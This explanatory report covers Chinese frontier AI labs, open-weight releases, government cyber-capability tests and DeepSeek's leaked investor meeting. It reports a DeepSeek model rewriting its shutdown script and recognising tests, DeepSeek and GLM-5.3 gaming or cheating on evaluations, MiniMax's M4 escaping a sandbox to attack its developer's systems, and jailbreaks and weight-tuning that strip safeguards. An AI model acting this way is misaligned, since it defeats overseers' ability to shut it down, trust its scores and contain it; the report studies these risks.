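# Chinese frontier AI labs and national security: dangerous capabilities, state oversight and state capital

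## Who builds frontier AI in China, and when does a model become a national-security matter?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. The American companies mostly keep their strongest models on their own servers. Many Chinese companies publish theirs as open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters (the billions or trillions of numbers that make up the model) and run or alter them without asking permission. During 2026, frontier models became good enough at breaking into computer systems that the Chinese government, like the US government, began to treat them as a national-security matter as well as an industrial one.

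### The developers

Start-ups only a few years old build much of China's frontier AI, alongside internet groups that were giants before the current boom. The two are not fully separate, because some of the internet groups have invested in the start-ups. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of Chinese share registers, traced Tencent's money to all five of the leading start-ups and Alibaba's to three. Both groups also sell frontier models of their own.

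- DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, who still holds about four-fifths of the Chinese operating company. Its current model, V4.1 Flash, comes as open weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, as Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, note.
- Moonshot AI, in Beijing, is a private start-up under Yang Zhilin. Its leading model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, with close to three trillion parameters, and it published the weights in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).
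- Zhipu, also called Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University's computer-science department and listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. It opened its flagship, GLM-5.4, to subscribers of its coding product in November and promised to publish the weights "responsibly", according to 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026). Access for outside developers was to wait for a safety assessment, and it opened nine days later, as IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026) reported.
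- MiniMax, in Shanghai, listed in Hong Kong a day after Zhipu, and its co-founder Yan Junjie keeps control through weighted votes. MiniMax places its newest model, M4, at the frontier of "both Chinese and open-source models", and it has published weights for earlier models in the series.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen family. It kept the weights of its November flagship, Qwen4-Max, closed, a break with earlier Qwen flagships that Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, describes. Smaller Qwen4 models still come out as open weights.
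- ByteDance, the private company behind TikTok, offers its Doubao Seed 2.1 series through its own apps and cloud, according to 杨 (2026), in *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布*. Press reports from August that DoNews' *字节Seed* collects have it sticking to proprietary models, although its researchers have opened experimental ones.
- Tencent, the owner of WeChat, builds the Hunyuan family and has published weights for several of its models. It matters at least as much as an investor in the others.

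Other developers include the phone maker Xiaomi, which in October had the top open model in the ranking by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm.

How close these models come to the American ones depends on the test and on which company reports the results. Moonshot gives K3.1 Pro 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Alibaba's charts give the same Claude model 59.6 on that benchmark and Qwen4-Max 48.5, though Qwen4-Max scores slightly higher than Claude on a different coding test. Claude's score differs by about seven points between the two companies' charts, so a one-point gap means little. 邓 and 张 (2026), in *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线*, report that Zhu Wenjia, a leader of ByteDance's Seed research team, admitted that ByteDance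 still trails OpenAI and Anthropic by a fairly clear margin. It is fair to describe the group as "at or near the frontier", though more often near it than at it.

### Open weights and hosted services

With a hosted service, the model stays on the developer's machines, and users send requests through a website or a programming interface (an API). Software filters can screen each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user. The developer can also keep logs, notice that one account has spent a week probing a power company's software, and close that account. If the model has a serious problem, the developer can take it offline.

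DeepSeek's filters run on its own servers and are not part of the model's weights, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. Copies end up on strangers' computers and with cloud companies that rent out the model under their own rules, and the developer cannot switch them off if it regrets the release. Training does build some refusals into the weights themselves, but anyone who has the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing.

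Any lasting protection therefore has to be built in before a model is published. Moonshot tried this with K3.1 Pro by removing material on cyberattacks from the training data. On its in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%, so the removal reduced the capability but left most of it intact. DeepSeek now assesses downloadable models and hosted services separately, and it tests the weights it is considering for release with the service-level safeguards off, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

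A three-trillion-parameter model is too large for a home computer, though. Even in a compact format of four bits per parameter, it fills about 1.5 terabytes of memory. A company, a well-funded criminal group or an intelligence service can rent that much. Defenders can run the model too, which is the main security argument for open weights. A bank, for example, can run it in its own building to look for holes in its own code without sending the code to anyone. DeepSeek makes this argument and adds that outsiders can inspect how an open model behaves.

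### Destructive capability

The worry about open release depends on what the model can do. A destructive capability is one that could materially help cause large-scale harm, chiefly through cyberattacks, chemical or biological weapons, or an AI acting beyond human control. The help is not material if the model only repeats what a search engine already returns or adds nothing to the models people can already download.

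There is a recent Chinese example of the cyberattack risk. In September 2026, a small group of Californian programmers announced that AI had helped them write a worm, a program that spreads by itself, which could have taken over millions of WeChat accounts if anyone had released it. AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* treats the worm as a sign of how exposed the app may be. The biological example is still hypothetical. A model could coach someone with little laboratory training through growing and spreading a dangerous virus, correcting mistakes that would otherwise have stopped the attempt.

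Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down an AI system. Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, found a small sign of what that might involve. In its tests, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down, and did so more than three times as often without the provider's filters as with them. The worm and the shutdown test are evidence of abilities, not harms in themselves, and people disagree about how much can be inferred from an ability in a test about events outside it.

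DeepSeek uses a slightly wider term, systemic risk, which also takes in harmful manipulation, such as persuasion or deception on a mass scale.

### The Mythos preview and its reception in China

Before April 2026, Chinese policymakers had mostly worried about more immediate harms, such as deepfakes and risks to children. That month Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, previewed Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in widely used software and turn them into working attacks, largely without human help. Anthropic held it back from general release and gave it to a limited group of organisations so that they could repair their systems first. Chinese banks and ministries run much of the same software, so they were exposed to many of the same flaws, but they did not get access to Mythos. Anthropic does not serve Chinese-controlled companies.

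By September, Chinese experts were describing a change in attitudes toward AI. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told AFP that Beijing sees AI as a very useful technology that regulation can ultimately manage, like electricity or the car, rather than as a "god-in-a-box". But Tse also said that AI had become a higher priority because of recent jumps in capability, high-profile incidents that served as warnings, and the speed at which AI development is itself becoming automated. Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, said the Chinese and American governments were arriving at "a more realistic and shared understanding" of the risks. Jia Zijian, the founder of a Singapore AI company, described the danger in military terms, saying that China is vulnerable if American models can crack critical passwords and China lacks defences, and that the same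 is true in reverse.

By then Mythos was one of several causes, and these interviews do not show its effect separately from that of the summer's incidents. Public debate is also a poor measure of government concern. Kevin Xu, a technology investor in the United States, told AFP that AI safety disputes do not "go viral in public in China", though he ranked the cybersecurity impact of unsupervised AI agents very high among the government's concerns.

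The preview also reportedly pushed DeepSeek to raise outside money for the first time. The dates fit. Liang addressed investors online in May, and in June the company closed a round of about 50 billion yuan that valued it at about 400 billion yuan (US$59.2 billion), according to Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. But according to an unnamed source, the message at the May meeting was that DeepSeek wanted to do whatever makes models more intelligent and had no interest in anything else. A company with that aim needs expensive computing power whether or not a rival has just alarmed it, so the link to Mythos is plausible but unproven.

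### Danger, asset and dependence

Jia's remark about passwords shows how quickly the meaning of "security" can shift. The same ability can make a model frightening or valuable, depending on who controls it. People who call a model a security matter may mean that it is a danger, an asset or a source of dependence, and they often switch between these meanings within a sentence. Chinese makes this easier because one word, *anquan*, means both safety and security.

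A model is dangerous when misuse or an accident could cause serious harm. This is the sense in which destructive capability makes a model a national-security matter, and it applies only above a certain level of capability, so a weak model can be a good product without threatening anyone.

A model is an asset when it adds to a country's economic or military strength, even if it has no dangerous capabilities. In June investors valued Zhipu at US$95 billion. ByteDance's managers were reportedly considering US$70 billion in capital spending for 2026. When asked in September about American labs' calls for a coordinated slowdown, President Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way.

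Dependence means relying on something that a rival can cut off, which for the Chinese labs is above all chips. MiniMax cites "persistent compute constraints" and the limited supply of high-bandwidth memory in China. It designed M4 to run well on processors from Huawei and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head. On 2 December DeepSeek published its code for running models on Huawei's Ascend chips. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the CCID institute, said that moving everyday use onto Chinese chips could free scarce high-end ones for developing the next models (崔, 2026, *DeepSeek再开源，这次又突破了什么？*).

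Foreign models are another dependence for Chinese labs. A lab can "distil" a rival's model by training its own on the rival's outputs. This is quick but leaves the lab reliant on a competitor for progress. ByteDance's Seed team says it decided against distilling, partly because a team that does so never develops its own method. In disputes over alleged theft, the accuser is protecting an asset, while the accused lab is dealing with a dependence. When the White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips, Washington saw a breach of its controls, while Moonshot's concern was whether it could get the hardware at all.

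This confusion makes decisions about frontier models hard to interpret. In October the Chinese commerce ministry proposed requiring government approval before anyone shares frontier models abroad. Many readers saw this as an attempt to restrain dangerous models. Brand and Lambert thought that reaction overblown, because open-source technology would get automatic approval. They also reported another interpretation, that the ministry mainly wants to prevent sales of Chinese start-ups such as Manus to Western companies. The rule could serve both to limit danger and to protect an asset. Alibaba's decision to keep the weights of Qwen4-Max closed is just as ambiguous. The company removed training data aimed at attack skills, but closed weights also stop competitors from selling access to its best model. Sun told AFP that China fears "security" may become a tool to restrict its technological development,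 a complaint that talk of danger hides a contest over assets.

The three concerns also support different policies. Danger is a reason to hold weights back, while dependence is a reason to publish at least the code that helps Chinese chips improve. Treating models as assets could justify either keeping the best ones at home or getting the rest of the world to build on them.

### The state bodies involved

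Responsibility for all this is spread across several parts of the Chinese state.

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online services and generative AI, and providers of public chatbots register their models with it.
- The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is the civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence service. Its chief warned in September 2026 that AI could jeopardise national security.
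- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the industry ministry, oversees telecoms and manufacturing, promotes domestic chips and software, and collects reports of software flaws.
- The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning commission, steers investment and large projects such as data centres, and reviews foreign investment on security grounds.
- The People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces, answers to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission. It does not regulate the labs and comes into the story as a possible user of their models.

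## How dangerous are Chinese models, according to tests?

Testers have far more evidence about cyberattacks than about any other danger. In July 2026, Moonshot's best model completed a simulated break-in to a corporate network in one attempt out of ten. By December, its successor was doing about as well in cyberattack tests as Mythos 5, an American model to which Anthropic restricts access. There is much less evidence on biological and chemical weapons, and the evidence on loss of control is hard to interpret.

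Two government bodies do much of the public testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US standards agency, NIST, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) is its British counterpart. Between them they have published results on models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot. Private testers and the developers do the rest.

### Cyberattack

Chinese models scored low at first. DeepSeek's R1, from early 2025, scored 16.7 out of 100 on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. DeepSeek's later V3.1 scored 40, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 73.5, according to figures that CAISI published with an evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking.

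The 2026 tests are harder and focus on exploits. An exploit is code that turns a software flaw into a working attack, and writing one used to take expertise that few people had. ExploitBench, a test from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. For each flaw, the model gets the patch that fixed it and must build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each milestone, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker wants.

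Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, earned 21.4% of the available credit in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8 earned 38.1%, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Mythos Preview 57.2%. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, but none of ten ExploitBench tasks that involve much the same work without stating one.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, scored 32% on the same benchmark (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). The gap was widest at the top milestone, full code execution, which Kimi K3 did not achieve on any of the 41 flaws. The leading models achieved it on an average of 20.

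The two institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a cyber range, a simulated network with a chain of built-in weaknesses. This one has about 20 machines, and the full attack takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access to the network.

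The Decoder, an AI news site, speculated that Kimi K3 may keep up on ordinary benchmarks but fall behind on exploits because Moonshot trained it partly on Claude's outputs. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced hacking, so those outputs would have contained little of it. Whatever the cause, Chinese labs closed much of the gap within months.

Zhipu's GLM-5.3 followed in August. Zhipu said it would withhold the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company said the model had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity and some that were about 40 years old. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat leading American models on one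 bug-finding benchmark but did worse than Western models on other security tests.

Several outsiders then tested it.

- CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model in an assessment of 17 September.
- Anthropic's researchers found that it could build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, and the same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*.
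- Japan's AI Safety Institute put its ability to develop attack code at more than double its predecessor's, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports.
- Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, saw it succeed at multistage attacks. In separate tests Irregular also saw it break instructions, as Pogorelec (2026) describes in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

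Anthropic competes with Zhipu and gains if customers think Chinese models are unsafe, so its figures on safeguards deserve some caution. The finding on capability is better supported, since two government institutes reached broadly compatible conclusions.

On 8 December AISI published the most recent test, of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had released in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first open-weight model to perform comparably to Mythos 5 on the institute's new ranges. On a small corporate network, Kimi completed the full attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither got through the hardest range, though two newer OpenAI models had. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) gives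 these numbers and a cost of about $42 per successful attack.

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the test shows that Kimi and Mythos 5 are comparable in ability, but not that Kimi is better. Kimi refused none of the tasks, so AISI did not have to trick or modify it. On this evidence, Kimi retained enough ability to take over a simulated company despite Moonshot's filtering of its training data.

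Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of both the best open-weight and the best closed models in every area tested. V4 Pro can help a user find and exploit security flaws but cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. The tests compared the August version of V4 Pro with its April predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, which appeared in late November, and agreed the fee with Concordia AI in advance. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek had no veto over the findings.

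### MiniMax's account of M4

MiniMax has disclosed some similar findings about its M4 model, but the company is the only source for them. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) summarises what MiniMax said it saw during training and benchmark tests. M4 broke modern cryptographic schemes that had passed peer review and had no publicly reported breaks. It found and patched numerous serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source software that companies run in production. It also linked several flaws together to escape from a sandbox (the sealed environment in which developers test a model), gain higher privileges on an outside machine, and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. The company then strengthened its internal defences and has kept some of these abilities out of the general release.

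Ma's summary does not make clear whether engineers told the model to attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. If they did, this was a successful security exercise. If the model did so while pursuing some other goal in training, it would be among the more serious signs of loss of control from any Chinese lab.

The cryptographic claim is easier to judge because MiniMax published related work on 20 November, done with a separate model it keeps for internal research. MiniMax reported the first practical attacks on several schemes that researchers had submitted to NIST's competitions for new encryption standards. In one case the model produced a break in a fraction of a second on a single processor core. In others it exploited programming mistakes in the official sample code, which is a lesser achievement than breaking the underlying mathematics. MiniMax released papers and code with the results,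 according to TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026), so other cryptographers can check them.

The schemes MiniMax names are candidates that NIST never adopted as standards, so breaking them does not compromise anyone's bank account. But their designers and reviewers had missed these attacks, in some cases for many years. American agencies have separately warned that AI companies' discoveries affect some cryptographic systems in current use. Martin also reports that on the day AISI published its Kimi result, Anthropic said it would block all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption.

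### Chemical and biological weapons

The tests of Chinese models described here measure a model's knowledge and which questions it answers. None of them measures whether the model helps a person make a weapon. That would require something like a controlled trial, in which novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model.

In Concordia AI's evaluation, which covers knowledge in the most depth, DeepSeek V4 Pro beat human baselines on selected biological benchmarks. The evaluators thought the model might lower the knowledge barrier for some dual-use tasks (work with both peaceful and harmful applications), such as working out why a laboratory procedure has failed or interpreting DNA and protein sequences. Help with failed procedures matters more than recall of facts, because practical mistakes would stop many beginners. The model had extensive knowledge of chemistry but was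 weaker than the best models in the comparison in both advanced reasoning and knowledge of hazardous compounds.

CAISI tested whether GLM-5.2 would answer sensitive biological questions. The model answered fewer of them than other Chinese models did, but far more than American models, and in greater detail. CAISI scored compliance and detail, not accuracy, so a confident wrong answer counted as much as a correct one. The results show that GLM-5.2's safeguards are weak, but not how useful its answers would be to a poisoner.

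Biology is also where filters on the developer's servers seem to help most. Concordia AI attacked DeepSeek's model with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, and adapted them as it went. The model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. Adding filters improved resistance to these attacks by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology, but downloaded weights don't include these filters.

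### Loss of control and manipulation

In Concordia AI's shutdown test, the DeepSeek model rewrote the script meant to switch it off in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. The evaluators found that it had only limited ability to replicate itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods, which are the abilities that would matter most if a model were to escape human control. A model that resists shutdown but cannot copy itself elsewhere is a minor problem, because its operator can still cut its power.

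The 40% figure also needs caution because, as Concordia AI notes, the model often showed signs of recognising that the shutdown benchmark was a test. It may have behaved better than it would in ordinary use, or played along with what looked like a story about a rebellious machine, so the figure could be too high or too low.

Other testers have found similar behaviour, so it is probably not specific to one benchmark. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported in October that a Chinese AI-safety group had found DeepSeek's latest model safer than earlier versions but still able to disable shutdown software.

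The results on harmful manipulation are mildly reassuring. V4 Pro's attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than its predecessor's. It also refused more often than its predecessor to persuade people on harmful topics, though still clearly less often than the other models tested.

### How far behind are the Chinese models?

The best current estimate is that leading Chinese open-weight models trail the leading American models by four to seven months in cyber capability. In general ability, the gap was roughly six to eight months in spring and summer 2026. Each estimated gap is the time between the release of a Chinese model and the release of the American model it matches.

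| Tester and date | Chinese model | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 5 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyber | About 4 months to release, 5 to open weights |

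The May figure comes from CAISI (2026), and the Epoch AI figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In July, AISI estimated the cyber gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its 2025 tests. It cautioned that this estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since repeated that jump, and AISI says the gap is broadly unchanged.

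In a joint report, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party go further, writing that Chinese models no longer remain "safely six months behind" in areas such as cybersecurity. It is doubtful that the lag has fallen below six months, since that figure is within AISI's range and at the low end of Epoch AI's. The chairmen's claim is easier to defend if it means that a six-month lag is no longer safe.

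A model that can break into the systems people use is dangerous even if a US lab has a better one. Kimi K3.1 Pro is roughly as capable as the best closed models were in June, and those were already well past the level at which Anthropic had thought general release unwise. The months between those models and Kimi are useful to defenders. Organisations that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anyone who has installed the resulting fixes is safer, but a hospital that updates its machines once a year has gained very little.

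The exposure is also permanent, because Moonshot cannot recall the copies of K3.1 Pro that people have already downloaded. And open-weight models will keep catching up with earlier closed models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects them to match today's best closed models in 2027, including the OpenAI models that completed AISI's hardest range.

Even a model well behind the leaders may be useful in a serious attack. In late September and early October, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House committees cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. It is unclear from those reports how much the model contributed, and a skilled attacker might have managed without it.

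A reasonable counterargument is that publishing a new model adds little danger if it is weaker than one anybody can already download. DeepSeek bases its release tiers on this reasoning, which fits V4 Pro quite well. But it does not apply to a model that sets a new record among open-weight models, as GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro each did in cyber capability, one after another, between June and November.

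### What the tests can miss

Developers who report on themselves choose what to measure and what to publish, and a frightening result can be good advertising. When Zhipu published its count of 2,436 vulnerabilities, it warned the public and also told customers that its product works. Outside tests help, but their coverage is uneven and they soon go out of date. The tests described above include no outside evaluation of M4, and no evaluation at all of Alibaba's Qwen4-Max or ByteDance's Seed 2.1. Concordia AI's report on DeepSeek's August model came out in late November, by which time Zhipu had moved on from GLM-5.3 to GLM-5.4.

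Testers may also fail to draw out everything a model can do. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5–10% without a prompt that Zhipu recommends, and hacking is more sensitive to set-up than mathematics is. In the joint test of Kimi K3, the institutes stopped each attempt on the range at 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), which penalises a model that reasons at length. They also ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, and based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. A criminal group with one target and plenty of time would keep adjusting the tools around the model until they worked.

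Other errors make a model look more capable than it is. The ranges have no human defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI warns that success there does not show that a model could compromise a well-defended network. Shortcuts can also inflate scores. Concordia AI saw DeepSeek's model search for answers directly or exploit weaknesses in the test environment, though it found few exact shortcuts. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 cheated, so that model's scores may also overstate its ability.

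Tests of safeguards have a more basic weakness when the weights are public, because users can remove the safeguards. The House committees estimate the cost at a few thousand dollars of computing. CAISI did not test any model with its safeguards removed, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. Concordia AI used DeepSeek's programming interface, so its figures without guardrails show the model as DeepSeek trained it, before any changes a determined user could make. Removing safeguards would make little difference to Kimi K3.1 Pro in cyber, because it refused nothing there.

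The House committees' report raises a different concern, finding that the behaviour and security properties of Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". An average score can hide behaviour that appears only under particular conditions. For instance, a model might write sound code in general but weaker code when a request contains a certain name, which a tester who never used that name would miss. CAISI's earlier work on Kimi K2 Thinking provides a mild, well-documented example. The model censored its answers heavily in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish and Arabic, so an evaluator who worked only in English would have missed most of the censorship. This falls far short of deliberate sabotage, and outsiders can check only part of the committees' evidence because the report has a classified annex.

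Neither Beijing nor the labs appear to have answered this finding directly. The closest thing to a reply is a general complaint prompted by remarks from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In Ma's article in the state-run *Global Times*, Liu Wei of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications objects that such talk uses security as a tool and applies zero-sum logic to risks that all of humanity shares. Liu may be right about some American motives. But the objection doesn't address the technical finding, and a Chinese bank that downloads one of these models would find it just as hard to detect what an ordinary test misses.

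## What have DeepSeek and other labs said about danger and national security?

Before DeepSeek published its policy on systemic risk in December 2026, its leaders had said very little about the harm its models might do. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, talked about chips instead. The longest record of his views, a leaked transcript of an almost four-hour meeting with investors, contains no remark about AI as a danger to China or anyone else. Two DeepSeek researchers have expressed more worry, one about jobs and the other about an arms race. Leaders of rival labs have mostly defended openness, and those labs' warnings have come in technical disclosures.

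### From the first interviews to Wuzhen

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had given only two media interviews by January 2025, both to the Chinese outlet Waves, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. In the introduction to the first, *The Madness of High-Flyer*, 于 (2023) described DeepSeek as a new organisation for building truly human-level AI and exploring the mysteries of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any mental work a person can.

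In the second interview, from July 2024, Liang guessed that AGI might take two, five or ten years but would arrive "in our lifetimes". ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, translated it as *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China’s AI Race*. Liang said that DeepSeek would not switch to closed models, partly because secrecy gives only a temporary lead and partly because talented engineers like to see others build on their work. When asked about fundraising, he said that money had never been the problem, but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips" were. This is a security concern about dependence on imported chips. Nobody in the interview raised misuse or loss of control, and ChinaTalk's editors noted that DeepSeek's mission statement mentioned curiosity but not safety.

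Liang met President Xi Jinping at a televised symposium in February 2025. DeepSeek then stayed out of public view until November, when Chen Deli, a senior researcher, spoke at the World Internet Conference, a government-organised event in Wuzhen. Gizmodo's *‘I View the Impact It Could Have on Society Negatively.’* reports that Chen was "extremely positive about the technology" but negative about its possible effect on society. Chen expected AI to threaten jobs within a decade and wanted technology companies to act as a "defender".

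The danger Chen described was mass unemployment, which has little to do with destructive capability. Gizmodo thought the speech sounded like the party line because Xi had called for a global AI body about a week earlier. That is a guess, and Chen talked about jobs and the duties of companies rather than a global regulator.

### The leaked investor meeting

On 20 May 2026 Liang spoke online to investors for about two and a half hours, then took questions for about another hour. A text of the meeting spread through Chinese chat groups in late July. Huxiu published a copy as *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026), and its editors warned that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it and that Huxiu had no original recording to check it against. Speech-recognition software had produced the text, and an AI had tidied it without marking who was speaking.

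There is better evidence that the meeting was real. 李 and 温 (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, reported for *National Business Daily* that an unnamed institution with a stake in DeepSeek had vouched for the date and the contents. Feng (2026), writing in the *South China Morning Post*, noted that DeepSeek had not officially confirmed the document. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang was reportedly so angry about the leak that he paused a new funding round. That fits a real leak better than a forgery, but it is hearsay too.

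The transcript is good evidence of what Liang talked about and of his general positions, but poor evidence for any single word or number. In Huxiu's copy, Liang calls "not open-sourcing" a concession. Another full copy, *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文*, has "open-sourcing" in the same place, which reverses the meaning. In *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*, Wu (2026) suspected a transcription error in Huxiu's copy. Wu must be right, because Liang goes on to say that the concession pleases staff, competitors and society. Someone also edited the second copy, replacing Zhipu's name with asterisks where Liang says that its openness feels forced.

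### What Liang told the investors

Reports of the meeting made Liang sound more committed to openness than the transcript does. According to Huxiu's summary, DeepSeek's strongest future model will also be open. In the transcript, Liang says that it *may* (*keneng*) be. He uses *keneng* constantly, so it may be a verbal habit rather than a real reservation. His reasons for openness were commercial and had nothing to do with safety. He saw no advantage in closed models. DeepSeek charges enough to recover the cost of its servers in ten months, and Liang believed that competitors running the same weights could not match that price.

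Liang also said that the published and hosted models were the same, and that DeepSeek would not give away a weaker version and keep a better one for itself. His one worry about outsiders running DeepSeek's models was that they might not get them working properly. ChinaTechNews reports that by December DeepSeek had moved to separate approvals for the published and hosted models.

This reflected Liang's view that AI was too large an asset for anyone to keep to themselves. He supposed that AI might one day account for a tenth of the world's economic output, and argued that a company trying to take that whole share would meet so much resistance that it would be left behind. He thought a rival content with 1% would beat one that wanted 5%. He gave the example of OpenAI, which he said had hoped for a monopoly but would face challengers, including Chinese companies willing to take less.

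Far more of the meeting was about chips. Liang said DeepSeek had about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips or their equivalent, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. He estimated that the largest American models used about 800 billion parameters at a time, while the largest Chinese ones used tens of billions. To train a model of the American size, DeepSeek would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's latest, not counting chips for research. Its entire 50-billion-yuan funding round would not pay for that many. He described the hardware gap as "four times plus two years", meaning that four Huawei chips did the work of one Nvidia chip and came out two years later.

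Liang was optimistic about software for Chinese chips. Engineers have long preferred Nvidia's chips partly because of CUDA, the programming system that comes with them. DeepSeek was building a replacement around a language called TileLang. Liang spoke of a "historic mission" to overturn the belief that Chinese chips are hard to use, and thought a year would be enough. He expected factory capacity to take longer, but doubted it would still be the bottleneck in five years. Huawei had allotted DeepSeek 16,000 of its new chips, equivalent to only about 4,000 of Nvidia's B series. Liang said DeepSeek was buying them mainly to help Huawei improve its software and tools, since it could get "some noncompliant cards" elsewhere, though he did not say whose rules those cards broke.

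ChinaTalk concludes that Liang has partly settled into the role of national champion. The Huawei purchase supports that, since DeepSeek bought more from a domestic supplier than it immediately needed. But Liang described his mission as ending a dependence, and he never connected it with defence or with keeping dangerous technology in Chinese hands.

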